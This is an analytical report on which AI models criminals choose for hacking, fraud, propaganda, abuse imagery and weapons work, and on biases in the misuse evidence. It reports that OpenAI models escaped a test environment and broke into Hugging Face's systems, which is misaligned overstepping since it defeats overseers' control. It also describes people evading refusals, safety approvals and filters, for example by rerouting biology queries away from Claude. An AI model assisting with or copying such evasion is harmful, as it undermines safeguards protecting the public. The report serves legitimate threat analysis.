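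Other security firms have found attackers using the same agents to organise mass break-ins. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a campaign that scanned millions of targets, broke into more than 900 and then concentrated on a selection of those. CloudSEK found another operator running Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents without any safety approvals. That operator's files listed over 12,000 backdoors in WordPress sites. An open-source agent's name is even weaker evidence of the model's tier than "Claude Code" is, because people can connect these agents to models from many developers.

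### The market for access

Criminals can often get strong models for much less than the official price. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. Kirk works for Okta, an identity-security company that spent several months investigating this market. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a site called silver.inc that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. The security firm Sysdig found that the people supplying silver.inc first checked what each hijacked system could offer.

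Claude Opus 5.5 has a list price of $4 per million input tokens, and Haiku 4.5 has a list price of $1. At 70% to 90% off, Opus would cost between $0.40 and $1.20, about the same as Haiku at list price. A reseller could discount Haiku by the same percentage, so Opus would still cost four times as much, but the difference would shrink from $3 to between $0.30 and $0.90. As the difference shrinks, the user's time matters more by comparison.

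The sellers' advertisements suggest that customers want the better models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers found more than half a dozen illicit services. One of them, Poison Claude, offered Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but not Haiku or Fable. It got its access by collecting the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

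Many of these customers are probably not otherwise criminals. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that people who use these resellers, known as "transfer stations", are often developers looking for cheap access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the market's growth to high prices and to regional restrictions that keep researchers in countries such as China from buying access directly. The advertisements are therefore good evidence of demand for strong models, but only indirect evidence of what hackers want.

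Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC5673, a China-linked hacking group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, use software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that several people can share the cost. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a tool that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Saving money may not have been the main reason, since a supply of disposable accounts also protects a group against bans. Either way, both groups went to some trouble to reach the premium tiers when they could have used a free or open-weight model.

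Resellers steal much of the AI access they sell. Kirk and his colleagues examined stolen data posted on Telegram in August 2026, which came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained dozens of working API keys, along with thousands of working session tokens for AI providers and other technology companies. A session token lets a thief into an account without a password. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised. Unit 42 has seen resellers start using stolen credentials within minutes and run up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. The security firm Truesec cites an operation with software for reselling AI subscriptions on almost 33,000 internet addresses.

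Nobody has measured how much of this stolen access goes to hackers, or which models they use it to run. A stolen key also helps disguise an attacker, because Anthropic and other companies will at first attribute the activity to the key's owner. Someone might therefore use a victim's Claude account even if a small model on his own computer could do the work.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. As with the criminal chatbots, customers' choice of product was a poor guide to which model they were using.

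### Reaching for an unreleased model

GTG-50020, the group that failed to reach an unreleased version of Claude, already had access to good models. It had tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over API keys for several providers, and it immediately switched its own attacks to those keys. It then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

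This is the clearest known case of criminals seeking a more capable model than they could buy. The group had already stolen access to models good enough for its existing attacks, and would have stopped there if it only wanted a model that could do the job. But Anthropic does not say why the group wanted the new model. The group might have planned to use it for harder break-ins, or to sell access to others, who would presumably have paid a great deal for a model nobody else had.

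### Skill, stakes and refusals

A strong model is most valuable where extra attempts cannot make up for a lack of ability. A criminal looking for an unknown flaw gains nothing from rerunning a cheap model that cannot find it. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after earlier tests with Opus 4.6. The two tests may have involved different amounts of effort, but a twelvefold difference is large.

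Some attackers already use Claude for this kind of search. Anthropic reports that GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had agents examine network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group tested its attacks on copies in its own lab, so mistakes had few consequences. It would have had good reason to try a less expensive model if one could find the same flaws.

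The operator's skill matters because a skilled person can catch a weak model's mistakes. In the earlier example, where one mistake ruins a fifty-step task, a success costs $65 on the weak model and $41 on the strong one. Suppose an expert checks the work after every ten steps and has the model repeat any ten that went wrong. Before counting the expert's time, the task then costs about $8 on the weak model and $28 on the strong one. The weak model would need about eight checks and the strong one between five and six, so the strong model is cheaper again if each check takes more than about $7 worth of the expert's time. A novice can't do this because he wouldn't recognise the mistakes.

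Novices therefore need strong models more than skilled attackers do, but skilled attackers may still gain more from them. Cisco Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what he could achieve with AI. The novices in its logs produced malicious tools that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks. The attacker in the OALABS case did better than most of these novices, so he may not be typical.

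A valuable target can justify almost any difference in price between models. GTG-50020 had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. If a run on a stronger model costs $20 more, it covers the extra cost if it raises the chance of a $1.5 million payment by one in 75,000. Someone seeking small rewards has to be more careful about spending. Cisco Talos describes a person who repeatedly told a model to "use minimum tokens" while asking it to find serious flaws in companies' systems, apparently hoping to collect bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report such flaws.

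Refusals can push attackers away from stronger models. Cisco Talos found a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a mainstream model to help him attack small apps that run inside Telegram. The model refused, so he switched to an uncensored one, which may have been less capable but did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. This is good evidence that an uncensored model can be adequate for a real break-in, at least against a poorly protected app.

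### How common are these cases?

Agents that carry out most of a break-in still seem to be the exception. Recorded Future, which monitors cyber threats, concluded that most AI-enabled activity it observed in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods rather than replacing them with autonomous attacks. It grades malware by how fully the malware uses AI, and placed most of what it saw at levels 1 to 3, where a model helps with a particular task such as operating a phone's screen. A small model could be enough for most of these tasks.

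Anthropic's report gives a different impression, because AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack in most of its hacking cases. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, and in its broader sample of banned accounts, only 6.5% had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Recorded Future could also be missing some agents, since a victim's systems may show how an intruder got in without showing that a model was giving the commands. The two companies agree that the methods are mostly familiar. Anthropic found that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique and that the main change was how much labour an attack required.

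The most capable models can already do more than most criminals ask of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Recorded Future cites the incident as proof that agents can find and exploit flaws with little human help. No criminal was directing the models, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards for the test.

Recorded Future doesn't identify the models behind the activity it observed. Like OpenAI's cases, its finding suggests that most attackers don't *need* a strong model, but doesn't show how many use one anyway. Some attackers need no model at all. Of the 215 software flaws that Recorded Future saw attackers exploit in those six months, 53 dated from before 2025, and 66 had attack code that anyone could download.

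## Does the pattern hold for fraud, propaganda, abuse imagery and weapons?

A strong model is useful for a break-in because a break-in takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. In most fraud and propaganda, a clumsy message loses only one victim or reader and the sender can try again, so small models should usually be enough. The published cases largely support this, although they seldom identify the model. Weapons research is the main exception, because some of it may be beyond all but the strongest models. For those tasks, the cheapest adequate model is a frontier model, if any model is adequate.

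### Fraud

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. One operation, which very likely ran from Cambodia, used OpenAI's models for all three. The scammers advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men on to Telegram, where people used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay for a series of "tasks". The operation also used ChatGPT for office work, such as analysing its accounts and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

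None of this is difficult for a language model. In a second operation, also very likely based in Cambodia, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and they used ChatGPT mostly for translation. OpenAI thinks a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches its targets, however much AI it uses. Targeted advertisements seem to have been important for the fake dating agency, and a more capable model would not have given its scammers a better audience. Their messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

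Claude's task in the fake dating apps was harder. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. There were 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Claude had to move each conversation through fixed stages, deflect requests for photos and video calls, and never admit to being automated. A weaker model would presumably have made more mistakes, but the studio could have tolerated quite a few, because each one lost it one customer out of thousands.

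The studio's paid workers, whose profiles appeared among the fake ones, got three suggested replies at a time from the small model. If each suggestion had only a 70% chance of being usable, independently of the others, at least one of the three would be usable 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). A person can therefore make up for a cheap model's weakness with very little effort by choosing among several attempts. This could explain why the studio used Claude where nobody was choosing among outputs.

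These workers also made live video calls, which Claude could not do. The studio may have found real people cheaper or more convincing than faked live video. Other offenders do want to fake live video. OpenAI describes a user, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, for live use. The user belonged to a group that seemed to be trying to recruit American officials and policy analysts, but a fraudster could use the same program. ChatGPT only gave technical support, based on FaceFusion's public documentation, and FaceFusion would have swapped the faces on the user's own computer. For this kind of deception, the quality of the video software matters much more than the tier of the language model.

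Neither company mentions a cloned voice in these three scams. That is poor evidence that voice cloning is rare, because fraudsters would normally use other software for it, and a chatbot company would not see that use.

The forum research also suggests that fraudsters benefit more from volume than from sophistication. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had mainly affected activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. A small model would be a sensible choice for this work, but it is unclear whether fraudsters choose one, because the versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used are undisclosed.

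### Propaganda

Propagandists mostly want short texts in large numbers. The Kenyan marketer decided what the tweets should say, had Claude write them in batches of 50, and used the same template to advertise shops. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

Price probably had little influence on which model the agency chose. If each article took 1,500 tokens to write, the network's whole output would cost about $67 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $535 on Claude Fable 5.2, at list prices. The difference is less than $500 for an operation that also had to run 70 websites and more than 300 fake social media accounts. Other campaigns have much larger budgets. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT about planned interference campaigns in Africa,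 and OpenAI reports that the most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. A propagandist has much less reason to economise on the model than a spammer who wants to write to hundreds of millions of people.

The required quality is also low. OpenAI banned a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news sites. A site in Ghana published one that was garbled because someone had removed the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Many of the operation's articles carried the byline of a Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist, which OpenAI found on 53 articles.

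Some influence operations demand much more of a model. In one of the Anthropic cases, an Istanbul company used Claude Code to build an election-manipulation platform covering all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, with about a thousand fake accounts. In another, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. A contact who knows the activist well might notice a mistake that a stranger would miss, so a stronger model could make a real difference. The Istanbul company would also have saved labour by using a model that wrote reliable code.

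But better writing does not necessarily bring a bigger audience. Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic rated eight of its nine operations, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The Category Four operation worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found that operations generally reached the most real people when state media distributed their content.

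The user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported even weaker results. According to OpenAI, one of the user's reports recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. The two groups that used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy did no better, and OpenAI put their activity in Category One.

### CopyCop's small model

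The best-documented propaganda operation that runs its own model uses a very small one. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that created more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, many of them posing as local newspapers. The network probably writes their articles with an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. With eight billion parameters, the model is small enough to run on a good home computer.

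The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model is fairly strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites, said so in an interview with French media, and the footage showed a script that called software for running local models. Recorded Future also found a login page for similar software on a domain tied to him. The exact version is less certain, because the researchers named two candidates partly on the basis that they were the most popular uncensored models that fitted Dougan's description.

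Dougan does not seem to have chosen the model to save money, since Russian military intelligence reportedly helps pay for the servers. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and said that Russia needed to train models from its own perspective. He had also asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use in retraining. This supports the least-guarded hypothesis, though Dougan wanted a model whose opinions he could change as well as one that would not refuse.

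This control came with mistakes. Some of the websites published the model's remarks about its instructions, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff date. Recorded Future thinks removing the model's refusals may have made it worse at following instructions. An attentive reader can tell from any one of these errors that the newspaper is fake, and a mainstream model would probably have made fewer of them.

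CopyCop nevertheless reaches more people than most of the operations that used Claude or ChatGPT. Recorded Future reports that its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four and have previously reached Category Five. The small model probably contributes little to this reach. The stories that spread are typically fake videos, dossiers and interviews with invented whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers then promote. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 had carried only rewritten news. The rewritten articles make a site look like a real newspaper until the network needs it, and a weak model is adequate for writing them because hardly anyone has to read them.

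LKM Company used Claude for almost the same job, filling fake local news sites with rewritten articles, and reached only Category Two. The comparison is rough because LKM's network was new when Anthropic stopped it, but it suggests that a stronger model adds little to this kind of propaganda and that people with the same task can choose very different models. CopyCop is only one example of self-hosting. The Chinese police teams that reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen may be a second, though OpenAI could not confirm the claim.

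### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. It reported more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512 respectively. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (IWF, 2026) reports 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up 26,362% from 2024, which implies that the charity found only 13 in 2024.

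The overall increase in 2025 was much smaller. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for the year, up 14%. If the charity counted both years the same way, nearly all of the 2024 total must have been still images, and their number must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again. Offenders may have switched to video once video models became good enough, in which case they do care about capability. But the totals also depend on where the charity's analysts look and what they happen to find.

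CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, children sent the service 420 reports of images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and none of these totals shows which models offenders used.

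An offender does not need a frontier language model to make such images, because image generators are separate models, and some are open-weight. Hughes and colleagues describe low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of retraining that lets people adapt a model to a particular purpose on consumer hardware, and note that communities have formed around it. Adapting an open-weight image generator, like using an open-weight language model, avoids refusals and bans but takes skill and effort.

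In early 2026, people could avoid that effort by using Grok, the AI product built into the social network X. They used its image generator to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls for a ban on the whole platform. Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that requires specialist adaptation from harm that a public product allows "out of the box". They note that Grok was explicitly promoted as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions.

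For someone already on X, Grok was familiar, required no installation and seldom refused, so using it took very little effort, whatever its price or its rank among image generators. If that effort counts as part of the cost, the episode fits the cheapest-model claim, but it also fits the familiarity and least-guarded hypotheses. It also shows that misuse can concentrate on a leading company's product when the safeguards are weak, even though people with more skill can adapt an open-weight model.

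Many of the people who misused Grok would probably not have gone to that trouble. If so, weak safeguards on a popular product lead more people to offend, as well as giving existing offenders an easier tool. This is an inference from how people usually respond to inconvenience. Testing it would require data on what those users did after Grok's restrictions changed.

### Conventional weapons

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four groups used Claude to develop weapons software or specifications, and two used it for procurement or intelligence.

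The Yemeni group had the most advanced programme. The group worked on a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, and used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because members returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

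A strong model is more useful to such a group than to a propagandist. The group could find some mistakes cheaply in simulation, where a weak model can try again, but a mistake that survives until a field test can destroy a rocket. Anthropic also reports that models are consistently improving in its tests of simulated weapons development, so a newer model would probably have helped more. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. A better model could not replace the hardware, though, and the four development groups already had relevant expertise and equipment.

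A team of Russian freelancers tried to build a swarm of attack drones. They used Claude Code to write the software and planned to put a small language model on each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The onboard model had to be small to run on the drone's own hardware. Counting only the models inside finished weapons would therefore miss the stronger model used to help build them, as with the surveillance platform in Mali.

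Much of the other work was easy. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and write emails that hid who the final buyers were. A small model could have done most of this. Anthropic says such cases are hard to detect because each request seems mundane. For the same reason, the manager had little need for an uncensored model. A Chinese group put much more effort into a proposal of over 200 pages for a torpedo interception system, and repeatedly asked Claude to criticise its drafts as a hostile expert would. A stronger model would probably give better criticism, but a person could also keep asking a weaker one.

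### Biological research and tail harm

The biological cases include the clearest evidence about model tiers. The bird-flu researcher got clerical help from Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that a more capable model would have helped him substantially more. For the poxvirus grant application, Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The two researchers got very different kinds of help, but they also had different aims, so this is not a controlled comparison.

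Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its newest ones. If that is right, small models are adequate for editing a paper or analysing routine data, but only the newest might be adequate for the most dangerous work.

After Anthropic banned the platform that served life scientists, its operator regained access within days and changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. The developer also wrote a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. In two other cases, which involved venoms and toxins, the researchers had no need to look for a more permissive model because Anthropic's filters let most of their work through. Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and this research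 concerned new compounds that could also become medicines.

None of the five cases is known to have produced a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic selected the cases because they could support weapons development. The cases show what researchers in sensitive fields ask of a model, but they reveal very little about tail harm (rare but very severe harm, such as a mass-casualty attack).

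Suppose an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 99% chance of no attack in ten years. A decade of harmless cases would look almost the same whether the risk was one in 1,000 or zero. Counting the models used in those cases would not help much either, because the person who carries out such an attack might choose a different model from other users.

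A somewhat larger sample has the same weakness. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If 8% of such efforts were weapons programmes, a random sample of 35 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

It may also be impossible to tell which efforts are harmless. Anthropic points out that skilled offenders hide their intentions behind legitimate research, and that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A company that looks for stated malicious intent will therefore mostly find careless offenders.

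### Comparing the harms

The evidence that small models are adequate is strongest for fraud and propaganda, because the tasks are simple and mistakes matter little. It is weaker for break-ins and weakest for biological weapons, where a single success could do the most damage. The strength ratings in the table apply to evidence about which model tiers offenders need and use, not whether the harm is real.

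| Kind of misuse | Capability needed | Models observed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Low for messages and translation; higher for long conversations that nobody checks | ChatGPT and Claude, versions not disclosed; a small model for suggested replies | Good on what fraudsters need, weak on which tier they use |
| Propaganda | Low for posts and articles; higher for software and for imitating a real person | ChatGPT and Claude, versions not disclosed; probably Llama 3 8B at CopyCop | Good that weak models can be enough, weak on how many operations use them |
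| Sexual abuse imagery | An image or video model, either adapted or poorly guarded; no frontier language model | Grok; the share made with adapted open-weight models is unknown | Good that the harm is growing, weak on which models cause it |
| Conventional weapons | High for guidance and control software; low for procurement | Claude, versions not disclosed; small or self-hosted models inside some systems | Weak: six selected cases |
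| Biological weapons | Low for clerical work; possibly frontier for the most dangerous research | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5; other versions not disclosed | Weak for research assistance, almost none for tail harm |
| Cyber intrusion | Low for single tasks; high for long break-ins by novices and for finding new flaws | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex in one case; mostly unnamed versions of Claude in others | Moderate: detailed cases, but few named models |

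## How far can the evidence be trusted?

An offender who uses Claude leaves records on Anthropic's servers, while one who runs Qwen at home may leave none. Published cases therefore almost certainly understate how common open-weight models are in misuse, even if every case is accurate. It is much less clear whether they overstate the use of frontier models relative to small hosted ones, because the main biases work in opposite directions.

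Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Losses at these six stages multiply. If each stage keeps 80% of cases, about 26% enter the database, but if each keeps 50%, fewer than 2% do. A moderate disadvantage at every stage can thus make one kind of misuse about seventeen times less likely to appear in the database than another. Finding out which model an offender used adds a seventh stage, because somebody also has to identify the model and publish its name.

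### Four distortions

An AI company sees misuse only of its own models. Most of the detailed reports come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell both frontier and small models, so the reports raise the apparent share of both kinds and lower that of open-weight models. They also miss small hosted models from companies that publish nothing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, developers and the applications built on a model, and that no single organisation sees them all. A company can also be slow to notice misuse on its own platform. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

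Local models, which people run on their own machines, leave no central record. Suppose 1,000 criminal operations use hosted models and 1,000 use local ones, and investigators detect 30% of the hosted operations but only 2% of the local ones. Investigators would then know of 300 hosted operations and 20 local ones, so 94% of known cases would involve hosted models, although the true share is 50%.

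Working backwards from the record to the true share of operations that use hosted models is harder, because nobody knows the detection rates and different shares could produce the same record. If investigators were equally good at detecting hosted and local operations, the true share would be 94%. But the same 300 hosted and 20 local cases would also appear if there were 4,000 local operations and investigators detected 0.5% of them, in which case the share would be only 20%.

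Local use often comes to light by accident, as when CopyCop's fake newspapers published model output that referred to its instructions. Developers of open-weight models also provide little information. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examined ten open-weight video models and found that their developers consistently reported very little about the risk of people making sexual imagery without consent, or about safeguards against it. The researchers asked the developers of all ten models for comment and got one brief reply.

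Published cases probably overrepresent frontier models and underrepresent small hosted ones, because striking cases are more likely to be published and people use small models for dull work. Open-weight models could be either overrepresented or underrepresented. Malware that calls a model is novel enough to publish whichever model it uses, which may be why Qwen's role in LAMEHUG is so well known. Hughes and colleagues warn that striking cases may show someone experimenting with a new tool who never goes on to cause harm at scale.

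The publishers' interests may also bias the evidence. An AI company benefits from reporting that its strongest model has hardly been misused, which would make frontier models' share of criminal use look smaller. It may also benefit from a dramatic case that shows how capable its models are. Security firms sell protection, and Hughes and colleagues argue that they have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. Both kinds of company generally keep the underlying data private, so outsiders cannot check how they chose their cases.

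*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of the four people named on the paper worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that one of them had co-founded. The MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew the paper after experts objected that it offered no proof, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The paper exaggerated the role of AI as a whole, without favouring any tier of model. Other claims do favour one tier, such as ThreatDown's description of freely downloadable uncensored models as "malicious AI".

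| Distortion | Apparent share of frontier models | Apparent share of small hosted models | Apparent share of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies see only their own platforms | Too high | Too high for companies that publish reports, too low for others | Too low |
| Local use leaves no central record | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| Reports select striking cases | Too high | Too low | Uncertain |
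| Publishers have interests | Too low in reports by the companies that sell them, unless they want to show off a model's abilities | Uncertain | Too high in some security firms' reports |

### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of banned accounts would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each model. Suppose a company's small models account for 80% of all use and 60% of bans. The small models would have most of the bans, but only 37.5% as many per unit of use as the other models (60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, compared with 40 ÷ 20 = 2). Criminals would then seem to prefer the stronger models more than other users do.

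That conclusion could also be wrong, because bans reflect only the misuse that the company detects. The company watches its stronger models more closely. If it caught 80% of misuse on those models and 30% on its small ones, the small models would account for 80% of all misuse, the same as their share of use. Criminals would then be choosing small models as often as honest customers do.

Ban rates also depend on how use is measured. One agent working overnight can use as many tokens as thousands of short chats, so counting bans per million tokens rather than per account would make a model popular with agents look safer.

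Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans but not the total number of accounts. Its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement statistics, reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), a more than sixteenfold rise in a year. Anthropic does not divide the bans by model or by reason, and its customer numbers were changing at the same time. In August 2025 the page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the later totals may include people banned only for signing up from an unsupported country.

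Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in nine of those appealed. Only 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they are probably not typical, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other bans were mistakes.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts. Anthropic banned more than 1,700 times as many in the second half of 2025, which was only part of the period the study covered. Most of those bans presumably had nothing to do with hacking, but the published figures don't show how many did.

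### What incident databases add

Public databases collect reports of AI harms from the news and other sources, so they don't depend on one company's view. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from three of them. But counts from these databases can be biased. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that one of the three, the AI Incident Database, takes its entries almost exclusively from English-language media and favours surprising or controversial events.

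An editor's interests can also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Of the 25 that concern political influence, 14 are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

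Many entries in the AI Incident Database would not show which models criminals choose, even if the sample were perfect, because the developer is unknown. The database has categories for unknown developers of voice-cloning, deepfake and generative AI technology. One entry in the voice-cloning category covers more than 400 scams that reportedly cost Australians $8 million, so a count of entries would treat them all as a single incident with no known model.

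*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also lacked a denominator. It analysed 296 deepfake incidents but found no official count of deepfakes to compare them with. It instead used the number of stars that people had given to eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars measure popularity among programmers, which may be a poor guide to how many people make deepfakes.

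Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing one period with the next, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If investigators always detect 2% of local operations, a rise from 20 known cases to 40 means the true number doubled. The method works less well for crime. When they tried it on AI-enabled attacks against large financial companies, they found one matching entry in the AI Incident Database for the first year and two for the second. They called the trend unclassifiable, noting that attackers "declare nothing" and that failed attacks go unreported.

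Detection also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose depends on how much each invests in detection, and that the criteria may change. If a company improves its monitoring of one model tier, misuse will seem to move to that tier even if nobody has switched models.

### When sources agree

Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when their errors would have different causes. Suppose each of three sources has a 30% chance of being wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the same flaw causes all the errors, the chance is still 30%, so the second and third sources add no evidence.

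The finding that most offenders ask for fairly simple help is reasonably well supported, because three sources with different weaknesses all concluded that AI mostly supports existing methods. OpenAI reads requests to ChatGPT but cannot see how people use local models. Recorded Future studies malware and attacks, so it can miss help that left no trace in them. Hughes and colleagues read forum posts, which may include boasting. It is hard to think of one mistake that would mislead all three. However, they could all have missed the same skilled, discreet offenders, so the finding is more reliable for ordinary criminals than for the most dangerous ones.

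The finding that mainstream products are popular with criminals has less independent support than it seems, because AI companies and Cisco Talos looked only where people were already using those products. The forums provide the best check, since their users could just as easily have discussed local models, though people who run their own models may have less reason to post.

Several reports can also describe the same event. Help Net Security, Flyingpenguin and OALABS all wrote about one attacker's logs. The AI Incident Database includes an entry on accounts linked to China that used ChatGPT to influence American debates on AI policy, a case OpenAI itself had disclosed. Treating the entry and OpenAI's report as two pieces of evidence would count one investigation twice.

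Most sources don't report the model tier, so there is little to compare. The malware samples and the OALABS logs do include model names, but the two come from very different tasks.

### What companies have to report and share

New reporting laws will not fill this gap. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers harm from catastrophic risks, loss of control that kills or injures someone, certain thefts of model weights, and certain acts of deception by a model. New York has adopted California's definition. A phishing campaign would rarely qualify under any of these laws. The two state laws apply only to frontier developers, so reports made under them would contain almost nothing about small companies' models. Mengesha and colleagues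 add that none of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports.

Financial disclosure is no substitute. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases. The law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and a scam that costs people their savings may not affect a chatbot company's share price.

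Companies could learn more by pooling their data. Leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Six large companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an information-sharing agreement. Very few details of how they share information are public, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The US government's AI Action Plan calls for a national centre for sharing information, but according to *AI Integrity* (2026), the plan focuses on critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop frontier models.

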